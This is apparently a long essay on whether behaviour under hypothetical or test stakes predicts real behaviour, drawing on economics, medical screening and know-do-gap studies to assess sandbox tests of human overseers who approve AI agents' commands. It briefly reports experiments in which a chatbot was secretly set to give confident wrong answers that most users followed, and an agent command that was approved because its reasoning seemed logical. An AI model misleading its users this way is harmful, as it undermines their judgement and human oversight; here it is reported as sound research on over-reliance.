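Fitzgerald's main argument is that finding no average difference between choices under hypothetical and real stakes doesn't show that an intervention, such as adding a label to a food, has the same effect under both. He says most experiments are designed to test the effect of an intervention, for example whether the label makes people willing to pay more, rather than to measure an average.

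Take an experiment on whether a warning helps developers to refuse faulty commands. Let Y be the percentage of faulty commands that they refuse. Let D be 1 if the screen shows a warning and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. Then

Y = a + b1·D + b2·S + b3·D·S.

Each term has a plain meaning:

- a is the refusal rate with real stakes and no warning.
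- b1 is the effect of the warning when the stakes are real.
- b2 is the effect of making the stakes hypothetical when there is no warning.
- b3 is the amount by which the warning's effect changes when the stakes are hypothetical.

With hypothetical stakes, then, the warning's effect is b1 + b3. An experiment run only in a harmless setting measures this sum, but the company that deploys the warning wants to know b1, which equals the sum only if b3 is zero.

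Suppose that developers with real stakes refuse 60% of faulty commands without the warning and 80% with it, and that in a test they refuse 70% either way. This gives a = 60, b1 = 20, b2 = 10 and b3 = −20. If half the developers in each setting see the warning, the average refusal rate is 70% in both. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the stakes made no difference and that tests can substitute for observing real work. Because the warning had no effect in the test, the researcher would then discard it, even though it would have stopped an additional fifth of all faulty commands at work.

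In general, the average effect of making stakes hypothetical is b2 plus b3 times the share of people who receive the intervention. Even when b3 is large, the two parts can cancel out, as they do here. An experiment that varies only the stakes cannot separate them, because it does not vary the intervention (D). Measuring b3 requires varying both the stakes and the intervention in the same experiment, with at least four groups of participants.

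Holt and Laury's second experiment has four groups if multiplying the prizes by 20 is treated as the intervention. In the equation, a is 5.7 safe choices, b1 is 1.0, b2 is −0.1 and b3 is −0.9. Raising the prizes added 1.0 safe choices when the money was real but only 0.1 when it was hypothetical, so hypothetical questions missed nine-tenths of the effect. This problem would not have been visible with the small prizes alone, where people made 5.7 safe choices for real money and 5.6 for hypothetical money. Fitzgerald uses this experiment as an example in *Money Talks*, and notes that even the average gap between real and hypothetical choices across all four groups was not statistically significant.

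In the 2026 paper, Fitzgerald re-analysed three other experiments that had varied both whether the stakes were real and another feature of the task. One of them, by Ceccato and colleagues (2018), was a dictator game with €5 and two envelopes, one for the participant and one for a stranger. The money started in the participant's envelope in the "give" version and in the stranger's in the "take" version. On average, participants let the stranger have 9.3 percentage points more of the money when the game was hypothetical, but this increase was 9.5 points smaller in the "give" version than in the "take" version. If half the participants played each version, the increase was about 14 points in "take" and less than 5 in "give". Subtracting the average increase from every hypothetical answer would then have corrected too little in "take" and too much in "give".

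This is only suggestive, because the estimate of 9.5 has a standard error of 5.2, which leaves a reasonable chance that the true figure is zero. In the other two experiments, b3 was small and not statistically significant, although the average gap was clear in both. Estimating interactions of this kind requires very large samples, and Fitzgerald had trouble finding experiments with published data that allowed him to estimate any. His algebra is correct, but it is unclear how often b3 is large in practice, and he has little evidence outside Holt and Laury's lotteries that it usually is.

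The best evidence comes from outside economics laboratories. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares hypothetical choices with real behavior in five field studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The researchers wrote four hypothetical versions of each study and ran the resulting 20 experiments with 16,114 people. The hypothetical answers nearly always showed the correct direction of the nudge's effect, but their estimates of its size varied widely. A test without real stakes may therefore show that a warning helps overseers, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the warning helps enough to justify the interruption.

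In *Money Talks*, Fitzgerald also guesses that hypothetical stakes shrink the effect of anything that works through the stakes themselves, such as a fine or the risk of an audit, because participants have nothing to lose. He expects hypothetical stakes to inflate the effect of changes unrelated to the stakes, such as the language of the questions, because people who aren't trying hard are easier to sway. Experiments on foreign languages and risk are consistent with this: the effects are 53% smaller in those with real payment. But in a later paper he warns against this kind of comparison between studies, because researchers who pay participants also tend to differ in other ways, including whom they recruit. If he is right about the direction, a sandbox test would underestimate the effect of penalties for careless approval and overestimate the effect of a red border around dangerous commands.

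The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Fitzgerald discusses a 2025 study that used hypothetical lotteries to compare physicians with students and found that physicians were less averse to financial risk. The researchers justified the method partly by citing earlier work that found no average difference between hypothetical and real choices. But real money might change physicians' and students' choices by different amounts, so the gap between the groups could widen, shrink or reverse. A company that used a harmless test to choose between expert and novice overseers could misjudge how the two groups differ for the same reason.

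### When the choice harms someone else

Participants in all these lotteries risked only their own winnings, whereas an overseer's mistake usually affects other people. For ethical reasons, very few experiments have compared real with imagined harm, and those that have rely on mild harm, animals or deception.

FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave participants money that they could keep or give up to reduce painful electric shocks to another person. People who only imagined the situation were less willing to profit from the other person's pain than people who really faced it. A second study added detail to the hypothetical version, including what the participant stood to gain. The more detail people had, the closer their answers came to what others had done in reality. This suggests that at least part of the gap arises because the imagined situation leaves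 things out, above all the temptation of the money.

Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a dilemma in which participants had nothing to gain. Philosophers have long asked whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and this experiment posed a similar choice with mice. Each participant came alone into a room with an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding a single mouse and the other five. An experimenter explained that when a 20-second timer ran out, the machine would give the five mice a very painful but not lethal shock, unless the participant pressed a button that redirected it to the single mouse. The experiment ended when the timer reached zero. No animal was shocked, and another experimenter explained the deception.

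Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. In a separate group of 83 students who read a description of the same scene, 34% said they would not press it. Students in the real situation were thus more willing to harm one animal to spare five. According to *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, they focused more on the outcome and less on absolute moral principles. Panic cannot easily explain the result, because students who froze until the timer ran out would have raised the share who did not press the button, and that share was lower in the real situation.

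A week or two before their visit, the students in the real situation had also rated ten classic trolley-style dilemmas on paper. Their ratings did not predict who would press the button, although they did predict something about how the students felt and thought while deciding. The ratings may have failed to predict the choice less because the written dilemmas were hypothetical than because they described different situations, with human victims instead of mice. None of the students answered the mouse dilemma on paper and then faced it in person. Five out of six students pressed the button, which also left little variation to predict. The result may therefore be only weak evidence against using questionnaires to choose overseers.

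Bostyn and colleagues knew of only one earlier study, FeldmanHall's, that directly compared hypothetical moral judgment with real behaviour. Colman, Gold and Pulford replied in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had published several such comparisons, using trolley problems, in 2014 and 2015. Even with these studies, the evidence is thin. The two groups in the mouse experiment also differed in more than the presence of mice. The group with real mice had to decide within a time limit while an experimenter was in the room, whereas the hypothetical group answered a written question at the end of a questionnaire.

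Brain imaging gives some independent evidence that real and hypothetical choices differ. Camerer and Mobbs (2017), in *Differences in Behavior and Brain Activity during Hypothetical and Real Choices*, reviewed the research and found some overlap in brain activity between the two, but concluded that hypothetical tasks often give an incomplete picture of the brain circuits active during real choices. These differences in brain activity do not show in which direction real stakes would change a choice.

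### Which way the gap goes

When the choices were hypothetical, people were more generous in the £5 dictator game, less cautious in the lotteries and less willing to do harm in the shock experiments, so no single correction could cover all three. Researchers have not agreed on what causes the gap, but the experiments point to several influences that can shift choices in different directions.

One explanation is that people want to look good. A person who imagines giving half of £5 to a stranger gets credit for generosity and keeps the money. The same wish could explain some of the answers about the mice, if saying they would leave the button alone seems more respectable to people, though this explanation is easier to propose after seeing the results. What looks good also depends on who is watching. In a study of AI safety, participants may suspect that the researchers want them to catch errors,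 and so refuse more often than they would at work. In a company that praises speed, a reviewer may feel that a quick approval looks competent.

What the person choosing stands to lose has clearer effects, and a test can distort it in two ways. If a test made the consequences of false alarms and misses both a hundred times smaller, the best threshold would stay the same, and only the reward for looking closely would shrink. Few tests reduce both equally. If participants have to explain every refusal before moving on, a false alarm takes almost as much effort as it would at work, while a miss has no consequences for them, which encourages them to approve. Answering "Would you stop this?" on a questionnaire removes the effort of stopping as well, which encourages people to overstate how often they would intervene. The direction of the error therefore depends on which of these consequences the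 designers leave out.

Making a scene more vivid sometimes brings imagined choices closer to real ones. FeldmanHall's second study suggests this, as does research cited by Bostyn and colleagues, in which people who judged trolley problems in virtual reality were more willing to sacrifice one person for several than people who read about the same problem. Live mice had shifted choices in the same direction. But a virtual supermarket did not detectably reduce hypothetical bias in choices about yogurt in one of the experiments that Fitzgerald re-analysed, by Fang and colleagues (2021). Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to buy a yogurt when they didn't have to pay for it. Fitzgerald estimated that this gap was about 5 points wider in the virtual shop than in the conditions with photos or labels, with a margin of error of some 16 points either way. A sandbox that looks exactly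 like a live system may likewise fail to make people choose as they would when the consequences are real.

People often don't know whether their choices count, although everything above assumes that they do. Brañas-Garza and colleagues gave 299 people one of three sets of instructions for an unpaid dictator game. Only about 30% of those told that the payment was "hypothetical" understood that they would get no money, and only about 10% of those asked to imagine the situation did. Only a plain statement that nobody would earn real money cleared up the confusion. How much people gave was also more closely related to their beliefs about payment than to the instructions they had read.

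Some experiments that found no difference may have missed one because people in the hypothetical group thought their choices were real. If people's choices depend on what they believe, and only 30% of the hypothetical group believe that their choices are hypothetical, the experiment will show less than a third of the true gap. People may also doubt a consequence that the experimenter wants them to take as real. Bostyn and colleagues therefore asked each student afterwards how sure they had been, from 0% to 100%, that the mice would not receive a shock. Oversight experiments could add one question asking how sure participants had been that a database would not really be deleted.

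## Do professionals perform differently in tests than at work?

Most participants in the experiments on lotteries, dictator games and mice were students or online volunteers making unfamiliar choices. Many overseers, however, are specialists. A radiologist who has read mammograms for twenty years has habits that might carry over to a laboratory test, even when no patient is waiting for the result. Medical researchers have compared how professionals perform in tests and at work, partly because health services use tests to monitor their staff. They have found differences even among experts, but not always in the same direction.

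### Radiologists who read the same images twice

In breast screening, a radiologist decides from a woman's mammogram whether to recall her for further examination. Passing a cancer as normal is a miss, and recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. Clinics keep the images and often learn later who had cancer, so researchers can show a radiologist the same case again and compare the two decisions.

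In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues compared how nine experienced radiologists performed in the clinic and in a laboratory. In the laboratory, each radiologist re-read mammograms that they had once read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had seen. In the clinic, their decisions about whom to recall had been significantly better on average, and the radiologists had differed less from one another. Perhaps people try less hard when no patient depends on them, and some take a laboratory exercise more seriously than others.

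Gur's radiologists may have done worse in the laboratory because they lacked a tool they had in the clinic, rather than because the stakes were lower. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis, software that helps to find suspicious areas, only in the clinic.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep everything else the same. Ten expert readers from the screening programme in New South Wales each re-read about 200 of their own past cases. Some did this in their usual clinic and some in a laboratory that copied it, and five did both, at least four months apart. The researchers compared how suspicious each reader had found each case at work and in the test. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's W, is 1 when two readings rank the cases identically and 0.5 when they are unrelated. Agreement with the original reports was 0.72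 for the tests in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory. When five other experts read one set of cases twice under identical test conditions, their agreement with themselves was only 0.77.

Moving from work to a test therefore added little to experts' usual inconsistency. That inconsistency is large, since a W of 0.77 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.54 between an expert's first and second readings. The choice of room made almost no difference, but taking away the women's earlier mammograms, which readers normally use for comparison, lowered agreement to 0.69.

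The readers also tended to catch more cancers in the tests than they had at work, the opposite of what Gur found. The increase was not statistically significant, and the way the researchers chose the cases may have produced it. Where they could find enough misses, they gave each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, so the catch rate at work for these cases was about half. A reader who normally catches more than half would probably seem to improve on any second reading, whatever the stakes.

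Together, these two studies are weak evidence that radiologists become careless when nobody's health is at risk. A test that supplies the usual information seems to reflect how a group of experts performs at work fairly well. It is less reliable for individuals. In 6 of the 15 comparisons between a radiologist's clinical reports and their test results, agreement was below the level that Soh and colleagues call acceptable.

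### When there is almost nothing to find

Cancer was far more common in these tests than in ordinary screening, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has it. By the threshold formula, an overseer should demand more evidence when faults are rare, and people roughly do. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes laboratory experiments in which volunteers searching images for a target missed more targets when they were rare, even with unlimited time. The volunteers were less willing to call an ambiguous object a target, and they gave up searching sooner. The experimenters changed how often targets appeared but not the consequences of missing one, so a low base rate can cause misses without any change in stakes.

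Evans and colleagues tested whether this happens to experts at work by slipping 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. They gave the cases invented names and spread them over nine months. Spreading them out meant that the share of women with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours. This time 50% of the cases showed cancer, and everyone knew it was a study.

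| | At work, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers the radiologists had missed at work, all six readers found seven in the laboratory, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. If the planted cases were typical, a hospital that screened 10,000 women, 30 of them with cancer, would expect to miss about four cancers at the laboratory miss rate and nine at the clinical rate.

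Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to the base rate, but the stakes changed too. They reply that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, so it can hardly explain why radiologists missed more cancers at work. That is a good reason to doubt that the radiologists tried less hard at work, but it doesn't address the consequences of false alarms. Recalling a healthy woman frightens her and uses up appointments, and screening programmes may limit how many women a reader recalls. (Soh and colleagues cite Australian standards of 10% at a first screening and 5% at later ones.) A recall in a laboratory has none of these consequences, so a radiologist could reasonably recall more freely there and would then miss fewer cancers. Lower stakes and a higher base rate could both have lowered the threshold for recall.

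Applying signal detection theory to the published rates gives a rough estimate of the radiologists' sensitivity (d'), about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only their threshold for recall had changed, they would have had to recall about 42% of healthy women in the laboratory to catch 88% of cancers. They recalled 27%. They may therefore have looked more thoroughly in the laboratory, where they had good reason to expect a cancer. But 100 readings at work are too few to rule out chance.

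The rates imply that the radiologists' threshold was surprisingly similar in the two settings, only about twice as high at work as in the test. When the share of cases with cancer falls from 50% to 1%, the likelihood ratio that a reader needs should rise by a factor of 99, if both errors are as serious at work as in the test. One explanation is "sluggish beta", people's usual failure to move a threshold far enough. Another is that the radiologists kept their threshold lower because they worried about missing a real woman's cancer. If so, the real stakes offset part of the effect of rarity, and that effect is larger than the gap between 12% and 30% suggests.

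Separating the effect of stakes from that of the base rate would require changing one at a time. Evans and colleagues explain that they could not do this because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would require them to read thousands of normal images. Gur's group had earlier varied only the base rate, in a laboratory. Readers' ability to tell cases apart across all thresholds did not change, but their confidence ratings shifted in a way that fits a moved threshold. Evans and colleagues also propose comparing cases planted in routine screening with cases planted among women called back for a second examination, who are much more likely to have cancer. Both groups of readers would believe that a real patient's health was at risk.

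### Knowing what to do and doing it

Research on doctors in poorer countries has found much larger gaps. In *Money for nothing*, Das and Hammer tested doctors in Delhi with vignettes, in which an interviewer describes a patient and the doctor says how they would proceed. A month later, the researchers watched the same doctors at work and found that they did less for their patients than they had said they would in the vignettes. The observation may have understated the gap, because people tend to take more care when someone is watching.

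Later studies avoided this by sending actors who pose as patients. Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, studied 340 health practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80% of whom had no medical degree. All of them answered vignettes about a two-year-old with diarrhoea and a child with pneumonia. They had also agreed to unannounced visits from actors. In each visit, a man described a sick two-year-old son at home, with diarrhoea in 178 visits and pneumonia in 162.

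| | Said in the interview | Did for the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea: asked how often the child passed stools | 46% | 30% |
| Diarrhoea: offered rehydration salts, alone or with other drugs | 72% | 17% |
| Diarrhoea: gave potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 21% | 72% |
| Pneumonia: gave antibiotics, alone or with other drugs | 84% | 64% |
| Pneumonia: gave the correct drugs and nothing harmful | 9% | 13% |

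Rehydration salts are cheap, widely available and the right treatment for this child. Most practitioners knew about them and gave something else.

Mohanan and colleagues describe the gap for pneumonia as small. That is fair for the strict standard in the last row, which few practitioners met in the test or with the actors. But practitioners gave antibiotics less often with the actors, mainly because a fifth gave no treatment at all. Some may have been right to hold back. A third asked the father to bring the child in. This child also needed referral to a hospital, and the researchers had no data on referrals.

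Studies of other conditions and countries found similar gaps. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that practitioners chose a chest X-ray or sputum test more often in vignettes than for actors with identical symptoms, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* reports that 36% of the Ethiopian health workers studied knew the signs of pneumonia, but only 20% checked for them. However, 43% checked for blood in a child's stool, while only 32% had named it as a sign of illness. That difference may be due to chance, or some workers may check out of habit for signs they forget to mention in an interview.

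These practitioners looked better in the test than at work, unlike Gur's radiologists, who looked worse, in large part because the interview tested knowledge while the visit also tested effort. A practitioner can mention an examination in three seconds but may need several minutes to carry it out, and the average visit about diarrhoea lasted 1.6 minutes. Gur's radiologists had to do the actual work in both places, so the test would not have hidden it if they cared less in the laboratory.

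Effort cannot be the whole explanation, though, because handing over rehydration salts takes no more effort than handing over antibiotics. *The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) combined data from more than 5,000 visits by actors posing as patients, mostly in India. In two of the Indian samples, practitioners were not short of time either. They sat in their clinics for hours but spent only 15 to 30 minutes of the day with patients. The gap between what practitioners knew and what they did was also larger among trained practitioners (40 to 80 percentage points) than untrained ones (20 to 30). This is partly arithmetic, because someone who doesn't know the right treatment cannot fail to apply that knowledge. Still, the results give little reason to hope that expertise removes the gap.

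What practitioners stood to gain affected the care they gave. When researchers sent actors with the same symptoms to the same doctors in their public and private clinics, the doctors treated 37% of cases correctly in the public clinic, where they earned a salary, and 57% in the private one, where patients paid them. The two clinics may have differed in other ways, but this is about as close as the medical evidence comes to changing the stakes for a professional at work.

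Even in private practice a large gap remained, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to patients' distrust. A patient who hears "you need an expensive test" may suspect that the doctor takes a commission, so the doctor avoids recommending one. In West Bengal, a well-publicised training programme barely changed what practitioners knew, but they treated more cases correctly afterwards. The researchers think patients trusted the trained practitioners more and let them practise what they already knew, though the evidence for this explanation is indirect. If it is right, doctors in the interviews did not have to overcome a patient's distrust, just as they did not have to do the work of examining a patient.

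The phrase "real stakes" can also mislead, because the stakes may be high for someone other than the person making the judgment. A child with diarrhoea has a great deal at stake in a visit, but the practitioner may lose nothing by treating him badly, since the father cannot judge the treatment. The practitioner may have most wanted to do well in the interview, with two researchers listening. An overseer who approves an agent's commands all day, with nobody checking the approvals, is in much the same position as the practitioner during the visit.

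### What makes a test a fair guide

In *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, Hayes, Hudek and colleagues (2020) identified 27 factors from 68 articles that may affect how closely hypothetical decisions match real ones. People deciding hypothetically are more inclined to weigh the pros and cons, think in general terms and want the experimenter's approval, which fits the interviews in Bihar. Decisions match better when people are certain of their answers and care about the task. The evidence on personal qualities is limited and mixed. In one study of donations, more educated people were more consistent, while in a study of lotteries, higher cognitive ability went with a larger difference in caution between hypothetical and real choices. The factors are best treated as things to check, because most of the articles came from behavioural economics,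 some of the factors were untested hypotheses, and Hayes and colleagues could not assess the quality of the studies behind the others.

The medical studies suggest that test participants need the information and tools they have at work, because a lack of earlier images or software can make them seem less careful. The studies also suggest that participants should perform the task instead of describing it. A test for developers could include a command that runs a script, leave it to them to open the script, give them other work to finish, and record whether they opened it.

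How closely a test must resemble work depends on its purpose. A hospital choosing between two doctors only needs to know which is better. Das and Hammer found that doctors who knew more also did more, so vignettes could help with that choice even though they overstate how well both doctors treat patients. But they would not help much. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that in Madhya Pradesh, a practitioner who gave the right treatment in the vignette was only about 14 percentage points more likely to give it to the actor. Correcting for errors in the vignette scores raised the estimates, but to no more than 42 points in any of the four samples.

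Those corrections were necessary because the vignettes were unreliable even as tests of knowledge. When interviewers repeated them several months later in two of the Indian samples, the correlation between practitioners' first and second results was only about 0.3. A test with such inconsistent results cannot predict performance at work well, however realistic it is. Researchers comparing overseers in a sandbox with overseers at work should therefore run the sandbox test twice on the same people, as Soh and colleagues did with their second group of readers, to avoid mistaking ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the stakes.

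## Do people check AI advice better when more is at stake?

The practitioners in Bihar had to diagnose a child themselves, whereas an overseer checking AI advice already has an answer, so checking means spending effort on a question that looks settled. By the inspection rule, higher stakes justify more effort only if a closer look would catch more faults. Experiments on reasoning without AI give some idea of how many more it would catch.

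### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong. In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The students had to estimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer. The answer is about 8%, because there are so many more healthy women that most positive results come from them, but people usually give a much higher figure. An overseer needs the same reasoning to judge an alarm from an AI tool that looks for something rare.

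Other problems tested different weaknesses. In one problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5. In the Wason selection task, students chose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule held. The researchers also tested anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.

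Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of another type with a bonus for a correct answer. Only one of the last two questions, chosen at random, counted toward the bonus. Students were randomly assigned a bonus of either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). The larger bonus exceeded the typical student's monthly income and had the buying power of about $2,350 in the United States. The table compares the two groups.

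| Problem | Extra time with the $130 bonus | Correct with $1.30 | Correct with $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | 48% |
| Rare disease or accident, in percentages | 47% | 11% | 8% |
| The same, in counts with a diagram | 52% | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about under-age drinking | 28% | 59% | 62% |

Students with the larger bonus tried harder, but only their gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. They spent 24% longer on the anchoring questions, but the irrelevant number influenced them just as much. On the two abstract problems, the data rule out a gain of more than about 4 percentage points. On the two easier versions, gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible, so the money may have made a difference there.

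Enke and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps people overrule a first thought but seldom shows them the right way to approach a problem. A student who pauses over the bat-and-ball problem can see that if the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the total of 120 is too high. The cancer question has no such simple check. Within each group, students who spent a minute longer on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to solve it. This fits with Dean and Neligh's experiment, where accuracy did rise with the reward, since anyone willing to make the effort could count the coloured balls on the screen.

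Some oversight is like counting balls in that it takes patience more than insight, such as opening a script to find the name of the live database. Judging whether an AI system's statistical argument holds is closer to the cancer question, and a reviewer who doesn't know the method may read a flawed argument three times and still approve it. People who design incentives may expect too much of them for this kind of task. Before publishing, Enke and colleagues asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one.

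### Pressure and accountability

Large rewards can make people perform worse, which psychologists call choking under pressure. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2005) reported experiments at MIT, at the University of Chicago and in rural India. Performance fell at the highest rewards on many of the tasks. The tasks required creativity, memory or motor skill, and included fitting pieces into a frame, memorising sequences and throwing darts.

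The students in Nairobi did not choke, since none of the small falls in the table is statistically significant. The difference from the dart players may lie in the tasks. Thinking about the money can spoil a throw, but a student with up to 100 minutes for the session can be nervous for a while and then start the problem again. If so, pressure is more likely to harm the judgment of a safety driver with a second to brake than that of a reviewer who can take all afternoon over a report.

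Overseers also have something at stake when they must justify their decisions to someone. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that this accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It helps most when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, don't know the listener's opinion, and expect the listener to care about accuracy and how they decided. People who know the listener's opinion can just adopt it, and people who have already decided tend to defend their decision.

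Accountability can also reduce reliance on automated aids. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people accountable for accuracy were less likely to follow an aid's recommendation when other evidence contradicted it. A reviewer accountable for speed, such as one whose manager complains about every delay, would probably be more inclined to approve.

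### Paying people to reject wrong advice

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) let people consult a chatbot while solving puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, the one problem type on which the Nairobi students clearly improved. They secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles, while those who could use it solved 71% when its answers were right and about 31% when they were wrong. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time.

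In a third experiment with 450 people, half received 20 cents for each correct answer and immediate feedback on whether they were right. With the payment and feedback, people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%. They also gained more from the chatbot's correct answers, so they had not simply stopped listening to it. However, they still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

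Participants received the money and the feedback messages together, so it is unclear which caused the effect. A participant who follows the chatbot on the first puzzle and immediately learns that the answer was wrong has a good reason to check the next one, even without the 20 cents. An experiment would have to vary the money and the feedback independently to separate their effects. The distinction matters because employers can raise the stakes much more easily than they can provide instant feedback. For example, a doctor who accepts a tool's wrong reading of a scan may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever.

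Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without feedback in experiments on when people admit they do not know. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly, though stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of them right. Five experiments involved 3,132 people in total. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

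The other three experiments added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and kept what they had if they declined. The table gives shares of all questions.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request, payment explained once (812 people)** | | | | |
| Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
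| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| **Advice on request, payment repeated at every question (843 people)** | | | | |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| **Advice shown automatically (853 people)** | | | | |
| Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Payment made people rely less on the AI. When they could choose whether to see its advice, paid participants asked for it on 4.9 of the six questions in one experiment and 4.5 in the other, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for unpaid participants. Paid participants also gave more correct answers. But those with AI still did much worse than unpaid participants without it, and they rarely said "I don't know".

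Paid participants with AI would have been better off declining to answer. In the experiment that repeated the payment rule at every question, they answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% wrongly. Under that rule, this works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without AI. Declining every question would have cost nothing.

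These losses could have occurred even if people took the money into account. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. In the one experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with AI rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without. Someone who is roughly 74% sure should answer. The stakes gave participants a reason to answer only when they were likely to be right, but wrong advice had distorted their sense of how likely that was. Grigorev also had a lot to lose when he let his agent's command run because the agent's reasoning seemed logical.

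The researchers acknowledge another limit of the design. The advice was almost always wrong, so any loss of trust in the AI would improve people's answers, even if they could not tell bad advice from good. Suppose payment leads people to ignore one more piece of advice in every ten, chosen at random. This does no harm and often helps if all the advice is wrong, but if 95% of it is right, they mostly discard good advice. The experiments therefore show that small payments make people rely on AI less, but not that payments make them better at telling good advice from bad.

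### More deliberation without better decisions

Higher stakes did not make people more accurate in the two experiments that mixed good and bad advice but gave no feedback during the main task. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked people to diagnose an invented bone disease in "Blockies", computer-drawn creatures made of eight blocks. A Blocky had the disease if it showed at least two symptoms from a list. After a tutorial and practice with the correct answers shown, participants diagnosed 40 images alone and then the same 40, in a different order, with AI recommendations, 12 of which were wrong.

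For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants expected a £1.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, a warning appeared on the screen, and participants expected a £4.50 bonus that would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90% and disappear at 75%. Everyone actually received £4.50. After exclusions, the low-stakes group had 24 people and the high-stakes group had 28.

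With AI advice, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also followed wrong recommendations more often, even though the bonus rules gave it more reason to disagree with the AI. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, which would have earned about £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group.

Johnson looked more closely at cases where a participant had first made the correct diagnosis alone and the AI then recommended the wrong one. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to stand by their correct diagnosis, with one standard deviation of extra time roughly tripling the odds. In the high-stakes group, the published estimates together imply that extra time made almost no difference to the odds. Johnson concludes that participants in the high-stakes group deferred more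 to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the estimates do not clearly show this.

Johnson suggests that the images were complex enough to make participants doubt their own judgment, and that under pressure they shared responsibility with the AI. This is plausible but untested. The experiment also changed the bonus, the accuracy target, the story and the warning at once. Both groups typically rated the task's importance 5 out of 5, so the life-threatening disease may not have made it feel more important. The sample is small, and a related measure, how often people correctly kept their first diagnosis, just missed statistical significance. The result is a good reason to doubt that higher stakes reliably reduce overreliance, but it is weaker evidence that they increase it.

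Another paper with the main title *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong about half the time. One group expected fixed pay. The other expected each mistake to take 80 cents off a possible $2 bonus on eight "high-stakes" reviews, and 10 cents off a possible $1 bonus on eight "low-stakes" ones.

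Among the 85 people in the first experiment, those who could lose 80 cents were more likely than the fixed-pay group to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and about as likely to abandon a correct answer. But on the low-stakes reviews, participants who could lose money abandoned correct answers more often than the fixed-pay group did. Haduong and Smith took the results as a sign that pressure leads people to use advice more appropriately.

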